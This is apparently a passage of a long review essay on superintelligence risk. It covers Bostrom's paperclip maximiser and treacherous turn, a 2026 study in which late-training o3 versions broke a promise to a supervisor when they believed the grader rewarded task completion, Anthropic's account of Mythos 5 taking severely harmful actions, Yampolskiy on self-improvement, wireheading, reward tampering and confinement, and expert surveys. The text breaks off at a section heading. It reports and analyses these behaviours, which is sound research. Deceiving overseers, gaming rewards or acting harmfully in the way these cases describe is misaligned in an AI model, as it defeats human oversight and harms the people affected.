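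A machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips would still have a reason to continue after making them. Suppose its goal is to make a million, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. Once it has made them and calculates a 99.9% probability that its count is right, stopping has an expected value of 0.999. A recount that raised the probability to 99.99% would raise the expected value to 0.9999, and a second recount would add another 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the machine keeps counting and may build ever better instruments for it. Bostrom had made the same point in 2012 about a machine whose goal was to make only 32 paperclips.

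The result holds only if checking carries no penalty. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001, the machine should make the first, which gains 0.0009, but not the second. Bostrom states this condition, and a designer could try to build in such a penalty.

Another fix is to let the machine stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies that it might reach 95% by a method that people would not find sensible. He is right that nothing guarantees a sensible method. But this machine has no reason to prefer an enormous project to a simple one, so for this design his argument shows only that disaster is possible.

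The word "paperclip" also needs defining. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether it covers staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has consumed all the paper and people. If a paperclip must have a fair chance of being useful, the maximiser becomes much less threatening.

Bostrom thinks such questions show how hard it is to write a goal in full. A programmer would have to define "happiness" in terms that a programming language contains, and ultimately in mathematical operations and memory addresses. He calls writing out human goals in code "hopelessly out of reach", whereas a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build. Yudkowsky adds that a goal that is almost right may be useless, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't reach somebody who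 is 90% similar to its owner.

This comparison is dated, because developers now train language models on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals, and current models readily interpret "make people happy" in the ordinary sense. Developers no longer have to define happiness in code, but they still have to get the system to aim at what they mean, and they can't simply infer its aims from its behaviour.

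A wrong goal is more dangerous than most programming errors. *Superintelligence 12*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a satellite navigation device. If the wiring is faulty, the device probably won't work at all, but if it has the wrong address, it will guide you competently to the wrong place. The disasters Bostrom describes are of the second kind, and could happen only if an AI's makers got almost everything right except its goal.

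### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing a system before release may not reveal a wrong goal, because a system with bad goals has as much reason as a good one to behave well while people can still correct it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he describes how this could lead to a "treacherous turn", in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong enough that opposition doesn't matter.

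Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety when more unsafe systems pass it. Suppose a new system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and 99% of safe systems pass. If half of unsafe systems also pass, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to about 66%. If 99% of unsafe systems pass, the probability stays at 50%.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and the sponsor is more pleased as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, the AI had deceived no one, and every test result was accurate. Bostrom also warns that if smarter systems have long been safer, that record could mislead people about a system smart enough for the trend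 to reverse.

IEET objects that this reasoning has "significant epistemic costs". If we should expect safe and dangerous systems alike to behave well, no amount of good behaviour can reassure us, and we couldn't even rule out that an existing system is waiting. The objection is fair, but it applies only to evidence from watching behaviour. Researchers can also change what a system believes and see whether its behaviour changes too.

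*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether models do what their developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training. Because it usually rewards what developers intend, both kinds of model usually behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

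They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could then finish its work only by using the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
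|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In further tests on harmless programming style choices, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

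This bears on two of Bostrom's premises. Training a model for one thing can produce a model that aims at something else, which supports his claim that goals are hard to specify. A model's good conduct can also depend on what it expects to be rewarded, and a treacherous turn requires something similar. But the study doesn't show that any model was behaving well while waiting for a chance to stop. Its definition of reward-seeking includes both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect another aim. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in the models that companies release.

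The method worked because the models accepted the false beliefs. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether it will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and then hide their preferences. A superintelligence seems the most likely to do this.

Tests can also miss misalignment when the model deceives no one. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because nobody had tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

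### Bostrom's proposed answers

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into limits on what a system can do and ways of shaping its goals. Limits would prevent a catastrophe whatever the system's goals were, but he regards them as a temporary help at best, because a superintelligence that can do very little is also of little use, and people will want to relax them. The treacherous turn makes good behaviour under the limits poor evidence that relaxing them is safe.

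The most obvious way to shape a system's goals is to write rules for it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post on this part of the book, uses the example of Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a superintelligent robot might obey this law by putting everyone into an artificial coma. One could define "harm" more carefully, but Bostrom, following Bertrand Russell, points out that we don't notice how vague our words are until we try to make them precise.

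A more modest approach, which Bostrom calls domesticity, is to give the system small ambitions, such as answering questions correctly. He thinks it may be feasible to specify good behaviour in one narrow situation even if nobody can do it for the world in general. But the system's definition of a small effect has to match ours. A machine whose main goal was to answer correctly might seek vast computing resources to check its answers, much like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips.

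Augmentation starts with a mind, probably a person's, that already has decent goals and makes it more intelligent, which avoids the problem of writing goals. Bostrom points out that this doesn't help if AI becomes superintelligent first. The process might also magnify flaws in the original mind or corrupt its motives.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal is indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines its basic idea as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Superintelligence 14* describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. The main version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act only where those wishes agree.

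Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do what is morally right, which it might be better able to discover than we are. He suggests that if there are no moral truths of the kind this requires, the AI should fall back on our extrapolated wishes or shut itself down.

These proposals remove the need to list our values, but somebody still has to give the machine the right procedure for finding them. One method Bostrom discusses has the AI consider every possible set of values and weigh each by the probability that it is the right one. He calls this "wildly computationally intractable". It is also unclear how to define "the right one" for the machine, and a small error in that definition could be as serious as an error in the values themselves. People might also agree on little of what they want, even after ideal reflection.

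### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still not see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless, though many people expect a really intelligent machine to see this. He grants that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but says the machine could lack whatever it takes to understand them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and Bostrom uses him as an example of someone who may be irrational but could still plan brilliantly.

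The orthogonality thesis uses a narrow meaning of "intelligence", but Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence as surpassing humans in virtually all domains of interest, which surely include moral reflection and criticism of one's own goals. A machine that excelled at both might not keep an absurd goal for long. Defenders of orthogonality can answer that people with a deep knowledge of ethics sometimes have terrible aims, so skill in moral argument doesn't guarantee good goals. That seems right, but it leaves open whether such skill would make good goals more likely.

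Petersen argues that a superintelligence would reason about its own goals, starting from Bostrom's view that a machine must learn any complex goal. Learning requires a standard of success. If that standard is some further goal, then the further goal was the real final goal all along, and if there is no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that we can fill in a vague goal by making it cohere with everything else we believe and want. Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and company over money, and we think he has learned something. Petersen concludes that a machine that reasoned about its goals in this way would have begun to reason ethically.

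Petersen then uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example against Bostrom. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She therefore violates Bostrom's principle that a rational agent keeps its goals stable. Petersen concludes that coherent planning involves cooperating with one's future selves. He argues that coherence, along with certain beliefs any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour.

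The weak point in Petersen's argument is the step from coherence to ethics. Unlike Hortense, whose goals conflict, a paperclip maximiser has a single goal that doesn't change. Petersen acknowledges Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. He also treats goals simple enough to program directly as a separate problem. His argument gives some reason to expect better goals from machines that have to work out their own goals, but not enough reason to rely on this happening.

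### Whether anyone would build a maximiser

In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He also sees no reason why clever machines would want to take over, but this doesn't answer Bostrom, whose paperclip machine has no desire to dominate anybody and takes control only because that would help it make paperclips.

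A commenter on the same post has a better objection. People look for an option that is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon observed, and then move on to the next problem, rather than maximising a single quantity. Combining many aims into one score and finding the best possible action both take a great deal of work, so a sensible designer wouldn't try. The commenter concludes that paperclip maximisers "have little to do with how minds will eventually be designed". Another reader replies that evolution made human minds messy, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal.

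So far the first commenter has been closer to the truth. Nobody built today's leading models from scratch around one goal, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that may appear only in some settings. But a system can do serious harm without being a maximiser, as in Anthropic's incidents, where the models pursued limited tasks for 10 to 34 hours at a time. The objection is therefore strong against the scenario in which a machine converts the whole planet, but much weaker against the general worry that a capable system will pursue the wrong thing too hard.

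### From possible to likely

Even a critic who accepts all of Bostrom's premises can object that they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. For the catastrophe he describes to happen, the first superintelligence must have a harmful goal, that goal must give it reason to act against us, and it must become too powerful to stop. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before, the probability of all three is 73%, but if each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. Bostrom's reasoning doesn't establish which figures to use, since the orthogonality thesis implies only that harmful goals are possible.

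Bostrom's side can answer that we don't need an exact figure to justify precautions, because we couldn't try again after human extinction, so even a fairly small chance of it would deserve a lot of effort. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or how long to delay. Petersen points out that money for AI safety could have gone to people who are starving now, and that excessive caution would postpone whatever good a friendly superintelligence could do.

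The chance of a harmful goal also depends on what developers do. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had tried extra training that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The company now says it was a mistake to leave this training out of the released version. It did so partly because it suspected the training made the model lazy and partly because employees found the alternative more usable.

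Anthropic thinks that current methods can probably correct the particular faults it found, but that the problem of making extremely powerful models reliably safe is unsolved. The improvement is evidence that training can make a system behave better. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this experiment.

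## Yampolskiy's technical treatment of superintelligence, 2012 to 2015

Yampolskiy approached superintelligence through computer science, whereas Bostrom argues largely from imagined machines, such as the one that makes paperclips. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2015) is a short book of ten chapters, several of which began as separate papers. It draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require, and on computer security, where Yampolskiy had studied tests that distinguish people from programs. He wanted the book to help found a field he calls AI safety engineering, which combines computer security with AI.

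### AI-completeness

Since the 1980s, researchers had called a problem "AI-complete" if they thought solving it would require a machine as intelligent as a person. Understanding language was a standard example. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) gives the term a formal definition modelled on NP-completeness, a central idea in complexity theory.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether a set of exams fits into ten time slots without clashes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If it grows as the square, doubling the input's length quadruples the number of steps. A reduction is a quick way to use a solution to one problem to solve another. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP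 reduces, so a quick method for solving it would make all of them quick to solve.

Yampolskiy replaces NP with the problems that people can solve. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes in a string of text or binary digits and returns another string, with people doing the thinking in between. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human being can do. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity. A computer may put the input into a form that people can use, for instance by playing a video from its binary code, but it may not help in any other way. An "AI problem" is any problem that the human oracle can solve. The three main definitions are:

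- **AI-complete:** the problem is an AI problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it.
- **AI-hard:** some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. It is at least as hard as anything people can do and may be harder.
- **AI-easy:** an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time if it could consult an oracle for some AI problem. It is no harder than something people can do, so even AI-complete problems are AI-easy.

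The first problem Yampolskiy classes as AI-complete is the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse in writing so well that a judge takes it for a person. He argues that people can solve it by definition, because it measures human-like performance. Any other problem that people can solve has a string as its input and a string as its output, so the judge can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. Copying the problem into the conversation takes very little time, so every AI problem reduces to the Turing test.

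Other problems can then be shown to be AI-complete with a shorter proof. For question answering, it is enough to show that people can do it and that a machine with a perfect question answerer could pass the Turing test. Suppose the judge writes, "I've just come back from my mother's funeral." The machine forms the question, "What would a person reply to the last remark in this conversation?" It sends this question and the transcript to the question answerer and gives the answer as its own reply. It does the same for every later remark. Adding the question and transcript is quick, so this is a polynomial-time reduction. The transcript is essential because the judge may refer to something said earlier. Yampolskiy says IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already answer questions that don't need this context.

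Speech understanding is AI-complete by a similar argument, since text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken one. Programming is AI-hard, because a perfect programmer could write a program that replies as an average person would. Yampolskiy doesn't class programming as AI-complete, because people can't write every program they might be asked for.

Chess is his example of a problem outside the class, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most about 237 bits, or roughly thirty characters of text.

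### Problems with the human oracle

*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) explains that in complexity theory, an oracle is a fixed set of numbers or strings. A program submits a string and learns whether it is in the set, and the same string always gets the same reply. Unlike an oracle, people disagree, change their minds and make mistakes. HumanBest is the union of all minds, but if one person says that a number is prime and another says it isn't, the union contains both answers, and something else has to decide which is best. HumanAverage has a similar problem, since it is unclear what the average of a billion love letters would be. Yampolskiy draws on *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007), which had already put a human into a model of computation. One version of that model gives the probability that the human answers correctly. This allows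 for mistakes, but only on questions that have an agreed right answer.

A more serious difficulty is that complexity theory studies how computation grows as inputs get longer without limit, but people can read only so much and can therefore answer only a finite list of questions. In principle, a program could store all the answers in a huge table and look them up in polynomial time without any intelligence. Every AI problem would then reduce to every other, so chess would be as AI-complete as conversation.

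One could avoid this by assuming that people have unlimited time and paper. Yampolskiy makes this assumption in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) to argue that human-level intelligence is special, because such a person could compute anything a computer can. But under that assumption, the theory is no longer about human ability.

Even if we ignore these difficulties, the proof about the Turing test isn't very informative. It works because a judge may ask anything, so the test can include any question that people can answer, and it doesn't depend on any fact about how conversation or thinking works. Complexity theory has catch-all problems of this kind too, but NP-completeness became so useful because Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems, many of them apparently unrelated, were NP-complete. Yampolskiy hopes to do the same for AI, but question answering and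 speech understanding, unlike many of Karp's problems, are already very close to the problem they are being linked to, which is conversation.

The proof also assumes that a human-like answer is a correct one. A machine asked to prove a hard theorem in topology can pass an ordinary Turing test without solving the problem, by saying it has no idea how, as most people would. The reduction works only if the judge expects the answer that the chosen human oracle would give.

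The classification has also predicted little about real systems. If question answering is AI-complete, a machine that fully mastered it could do every human mental task. Language models now answer questions and write programs very well, yet GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. This doesn't refute the theory, because its definitions require a method that works in every case, and no model has one. But a system can be excellent in practice at an AI-complete problem and still lack an ordinary human ability.

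The theory helps even less with intelligence beyond the human level. A system that solved every AI problem would match the human oracle, and the definitions don't rank anything above that. If the oracle is HumanBest, the system would be the all-round expert that Genewein and colleagues place between AGI and ASI. The AI-hard class includes problems that people can't solve, but it doesn't separate those that a superintelligence might solve from those that no computer can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

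In the same paper, Yampolskiy describes superintelligence as an agent that outperforms all others "over all possible environments". Leike and Hutter later proved that no such agent can exist.

### The universe of minds

In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy tries to describe every possible mind. He treats all minds as software because, if minds are physical, an accurate enough program could simulate any of them. A computer stores a program as a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number in binary. Each mind therefore has its own number, though not every number encodes a mind.

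He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. His first proof copies a mind whose favourite number is 7 and changes the favourite number to 8, then to 9, and so on. If knowing one different fact makes a different mind, the series never ends. His second proof makes new minds by adding a delay after each step of a mind's thinking, first of one nanosecond, then two, then three. Because every mind is a whole number, the set is countable, so one could list the minds in an order where each eventually appears. There is a smallest mind but no largest, unless physics sets a limit.

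In theory, a simple program could produce the list by checking each whole number in turn and keeping those that encode minds. But Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide from a program's code whether it behaves intelligently. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on each check, but this would exclude any mind that takes too long to show its intelligence, and his second proof produces infinitely many such minds.

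About 7 billion people were alive when Yampolskiy wrote, and about 100 billion had ever lived. The space of possible minds is infinite, so human minds are a tiny part of it. He concludes that studying this space, a field he names "intellectology", will highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting them in charge of us.

The infinity of minds doesn't support that conclusion. The favourite-number proof produces infinitely many kind minds or infinitely many cruel ones, depending on the mind it starts with. To say what "most" minds are like, we need to weight them, because infinitely many minds can't all be equally probable. Any set of probabilities over a countable list gives nearly all the weight to a finite number of entries, and how people build AI determines which entries those are. The argument does show that a mind doesn't have to resemble a human one, which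 is useful against anyone who assumes it must.

Yampolskiy also argues that we could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of states and those minds have far more. We couldn't keep track of every state, but understanding something usually means knowing the rule it follows. A child can understand a counter that has more possible readings than a brain has states.

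Much of the rest of the paper collects other writers' classifications of minds. The engineer J. Storrs Hall, for example, uses "diahuman" for an AI with human-level abilities in some areas but no general intelligence, and "allohuman" for one that is as capable as people but in different areas. Both words describe today's uneven systems better than "human-level" does.

### Kinds of self-improving software

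In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he divides programs that change themselves into three classes:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to hide from security software.
- **Self-improvement** makes a program better but leaves its basic method alone. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% more efficient when run on its own code, then another 3%, and soon nothing more.
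- **Recursive self-improvement** makes a program better at improving itself. It could replace its whole method with a new one, and do so many times.

Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but adding more memory doesn't, because the system gets no better at improving itself. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

A recursive system could look for improvements by brute force, checking every possible program up to a certain length and choosing one it can prove is better. This always works in theory, but there are about 10^301 possible programs of just 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the system could design and test its successor as an engineer would. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a conference paper drawn from the book, also separates direct improvement, in which the system makes all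 the changes itself, from indirect improvement by people and AI together. Developers using ever better software tools were already doing a limited version of indirect improvement, but Yampolskiy doesn't count it as true self-improvement because the people stay the same.

### The obstacles to endless improvement

Yampolskiy lists more than a dozen reasons why recursive self-improvement might stop or never start, many of which would also raise what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. The most certain is that computation takes matter, energy and time, so it can't grow forever. Some problems also leave no room for improvement. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a more intelligent machine couldn't improve on perfect play. These limits rule out endless improvement, but Yampolskiy says we are probably very far from them, which leaves plenty of room for superintelligence.

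Other obstacles come from mathematical logic. Rice's theorem implies that a system can't test for intelligence in every program it might find. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that required a proof that its successor would reason correctly might therefore never get one if the successor reasoned the same way. But these obstacles apply to systems that require certainty or have to judge arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy acknowledges that a program designed for a specific purpose avoids the problem with Rice's theorem. Engineers routinely improve software by testing it, without proving that the new version is better.

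Testing is also difficult. If one version plays better chess and another better poker, it isn't obvious which is more intelligent, and nobody knows how to test intelligence far above their own level. Small bugs that are harmless at first could also accumulate over generations until the system fails or misjudges its successors. These seem to be the most realistic obstacles, since they would affect any system that has to choose between versions of itself.

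Yampolskiy describes a "Munchausen obstacle" to self-improvement, named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system might grow too complex to understand itself even as it became more intelligent, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. But improvement doesn't always require understanding. Developers have made neural networks far more capable by training larger ones, although nobody fully understands how the networks work.

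He also reports a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney on how little new information a self-improving program can create. If each version produces the next without outside input, anyone can reconstruct version *n* from the first program and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits of information. A program can still become more capable while adding little information. The rules of chess, for example, are short and already determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes a huge amount of computation. Mahoney's result also leaves out what a real system could learn from experiments, books and people.

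Finally, Yampolskiy attempts to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible:

1. Suppose a program can't solve problems of some difficulty X.
2. Suppose it changes its own code and can then solve one.
3. The change was something the original program did, so it counts as part of the solution.
4. The original program could therefore solve the problem after all, which contradicts the first step.

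The proof uses "can't solve" in two senses. In the first step, it has to mean that the program in its current form can't solve the problem, but the contradiction arises only if it means that the program could never solve it, even by changing. The same reasoning would prove that a child who can't do calculus will never learn it. If "can solve" includes whatever a program could do after improving itself, which Bostrom calls indirect reach, then self-improvement adds nothing to what the program "can" do. But this is true by definition and doesn't stop the program from becoming superintelligent.

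Despite this list, Yampolskiy thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not, as he says in his 2017 reply to six arguments against runaway growth by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh's arguments closely match the obstacles Yampolskiy had listed himself, but he now finds them weaker than they look. He answers the objection that returns diminish by pointing out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, although each term is smaller than the last. But the sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved at this rate would never stop improving, but its growth would be too slow to be an explosion. Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's best objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it, which is close to Chalmers's worry about the proportionality thesis.

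The book's chapter on self-improvement has a section headed "RSI Convergence Theorem", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The 2015 paper presents the idea as an "intuition" and doesn't prove it. Yampolskiy suggests that all recursively self-improving systems would end up with the same design, because each would try to run faster by reducing its code to the smallest program with the greatest possible intelligence. In a review of *Artificial Superintelligence* on his blog, Peter McCluskey (2015) thinks no experienced programmer would make this mistake. He has a point, since shorter programs are often slower. A program that looks up stored answers may be much longer than one that calculates them each time, but also much faster.

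### Proving an invention, and wireheading

One chapter explains how an inventor could prove that they had built a superintelligence without letting anyone see it. *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) sets out the method. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The inventor's system would solve more AI-complete puzzles than people could have solved in the same time. If the puzzles needed 50 billion hours of human effort and the system finished in one hour, even all 7 billion people then alive couldn't have produced the answers.

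In another example, the system describes 100 billion random images in two minutes, and human graders check a random sample. If a tenth of the descriptions were bad, a sample of 50 would miss all the bad ones only about 0.5% of the time. But a system could pass just by being fast, without being better than people at anything else. A large enough bank of computers running ordinary image-recognition software might now pass the image test. The method also reveals 100 billion answers that rivals could use to train their own systems, whereas a true zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true.

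A more useful chapter covers wireheading. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains, ignoring food and water until they died. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) uses it to mean triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Two early cases involve Eurisko, the program that won the naval war game. It once changed its own rules so that making no errors was worth as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. Another time, one of its rules got a very high rating by adding itself to the list of rules credited with successes.

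Eurisko's programmer, Douglas Lenat, solved the problem by moving the code that judged success out of the program's reach. Yampolskiy expects this to work for weaker systems, but thinks a superintelligence would break through the barrier or persuade somebody to remove it.

Many researchers thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent wouldn't wirehead. They argued that a machine built to win chess games would predict that adding to its win counter doesn't win any games, so the change would be a mistake by its present goals. Yampolskiy replies that no agent can predict the results of every change. If a machine is right about 99% of its decisions to modify itself, but makes trillions of decisions a second, it will make a wrong change almost immediately.

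This assumes that all those decisions are about changes the machine makes to itself. If it considered one such change a day, it would make its first mistake after 100 days on average. If it checked each change five times and the checks failed independently, only one harmful change in ten billion would get through. The objection is stronger if the checks all miss the same errors, because repeating them wouldn't help.

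Later work gives some support to his doubts. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves, under an extra assumption, that certain agents won't wirehead directly. Without that assumption, an agent whose goal is defined by the state of the world can still prefer to deceive itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and that a capable agent might replace this program with one that always gives the maximum reward.

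Another chapter discusses how to confine a superintelligent system so that it can't escape or manipulate the people who communicate with it.

### How reviewers received the book

J. Beidler of the University of Scranton reviewed *Artificial Superintelligence* in 2016 for *CHOICE*, an American magazine for academic libraries. In the extract on the publisher's page, Beidler calls the book "very interesting" and "highly recommended", and says that a late chapter on efficiency does a good job of unifying the rest. Beidler also describes the analogy with NP-completeness there, but doesn't examine whether it works. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, calls the book "an excellent resource" for readers who want to understand the threat from AI.

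McCluskey liked it much less. He had hoped to learn which kinds of software were most likely to work, and he thought the chapter on proving an invention was a "cute game". He was puzzled by a suggestion that we might convince robots to worship humans as gods. He easily rejected another suggestion, that AIs might need us for our psychokinetic powers. He also complained that Yampolskiy hadn't adapted the papers to fit together, so that some sentences seemed to appear twice. He recommended the book only to people who had already read other authors on the subject.

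Beidler and McCluskey disagree partly because they wanted different things from the book. It is valuable as a collection of ideas and references, and its chapters on wireheading and self-improvement bring together a lot of scattered work. McCluskey's complaint that it doesn't weigh those ideas is also fair. For instance, its list of obstacles to self-improvement includes a hard physical limit and a proof that depends on an ambiguous word, with little to indicate which matters more.

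### Theorems and scenarios

Bostrom usually describes a situation, such as one project getting far ahead of its rivals, and asks what would follow from it. Yampolskiy more often starts with a definition or a known theorem and asks what it allows, or collects every proposal he can find and sorts them into types. Bostrom's method is better for deciding what to worry about first. He argues, for example, that the speed of takeoff matters more than the exact design of the machine, while a taxonomy sorts its entries without ranking them by importance.

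Mistakes are easier to find in Yampolskiy's method than in Bostrom's. Anyone can identify the step at which Yampolskiy's impossibility proof fails, whereas it is much harder to refute Bostrom's judgement that a slow takeoff is unlikely. But the theorems Yampolskiy borrows rarely settle the questions that matter most. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people will want to know whether engineers can check one particular AI well enough to trust it. Yampolskiy has to estimate what is likely to answer that, as Bostrom does.

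Yampolskiy's background in security also affects what he counts as a solution. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a defence that works 99% of the time may be worthless against an opponent that can keep trying. This standard makes sense if a superintelligence would look for flaws in its safeguards, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. It is less convincing when the errors are accidental and people have time to correct them. Yampolskiy applies the same standard in his later work on control.

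## Surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people, 2012 to 2023

One way to estimate when superintelligence will arrive is to ask the people who work on AI. Bostrom's scenarios and Yampolskiy's theorems don't give a date, and hardware trends had proved a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Bostrom ran a survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller while he was writing his 2014 book. Other researchers ran larger surveys in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts followed with another in 2024. All of these answers are now dated, because even the 2023 respondents wrote before three more years of rapid progress.

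### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report 170 responses to 549 invitations. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these might have associated the questionnaire with particular camps.

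This is a fairly low bar, since such a machine could be useless in a large minority of professions and ordinary in the rest. The bar is even lower if "a typical human" is taken literally, because a typical human can't perform surgery at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon. One expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" as well, since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the ones in which most people work. A machine that could drive, sell and do office work would come much closer to meeting the second definition than the first.

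Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The table shows each group's median year for a 50% chance, and the median probabilities that superintelligence would follow HLMI within 2 years and within 30 years.

| Group | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
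|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who took part. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences. People who work on AGI may well expect it sooner, and they were also the most willing to answer. The other three groups chose 2048 or 2050, so "around 2050" might have been a fairer summary. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Anyone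 who belonged to two groups counted in both.

The choice between mean and median matters even more. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median. A few very late answers pulled the mean up, since respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but could not sensibly choose one before the survey. Neither figure includes the seven people who ticked "never".

Müller and Bostrom's follow-up question described superintelligence as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They conclude that experts expect it less than 30 years after HLMI. That fits the AGI group's answers well, but the most cited authors gave superintelligence at most a 50% chance of arriving in that time.

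### Every task, better and more cheaply

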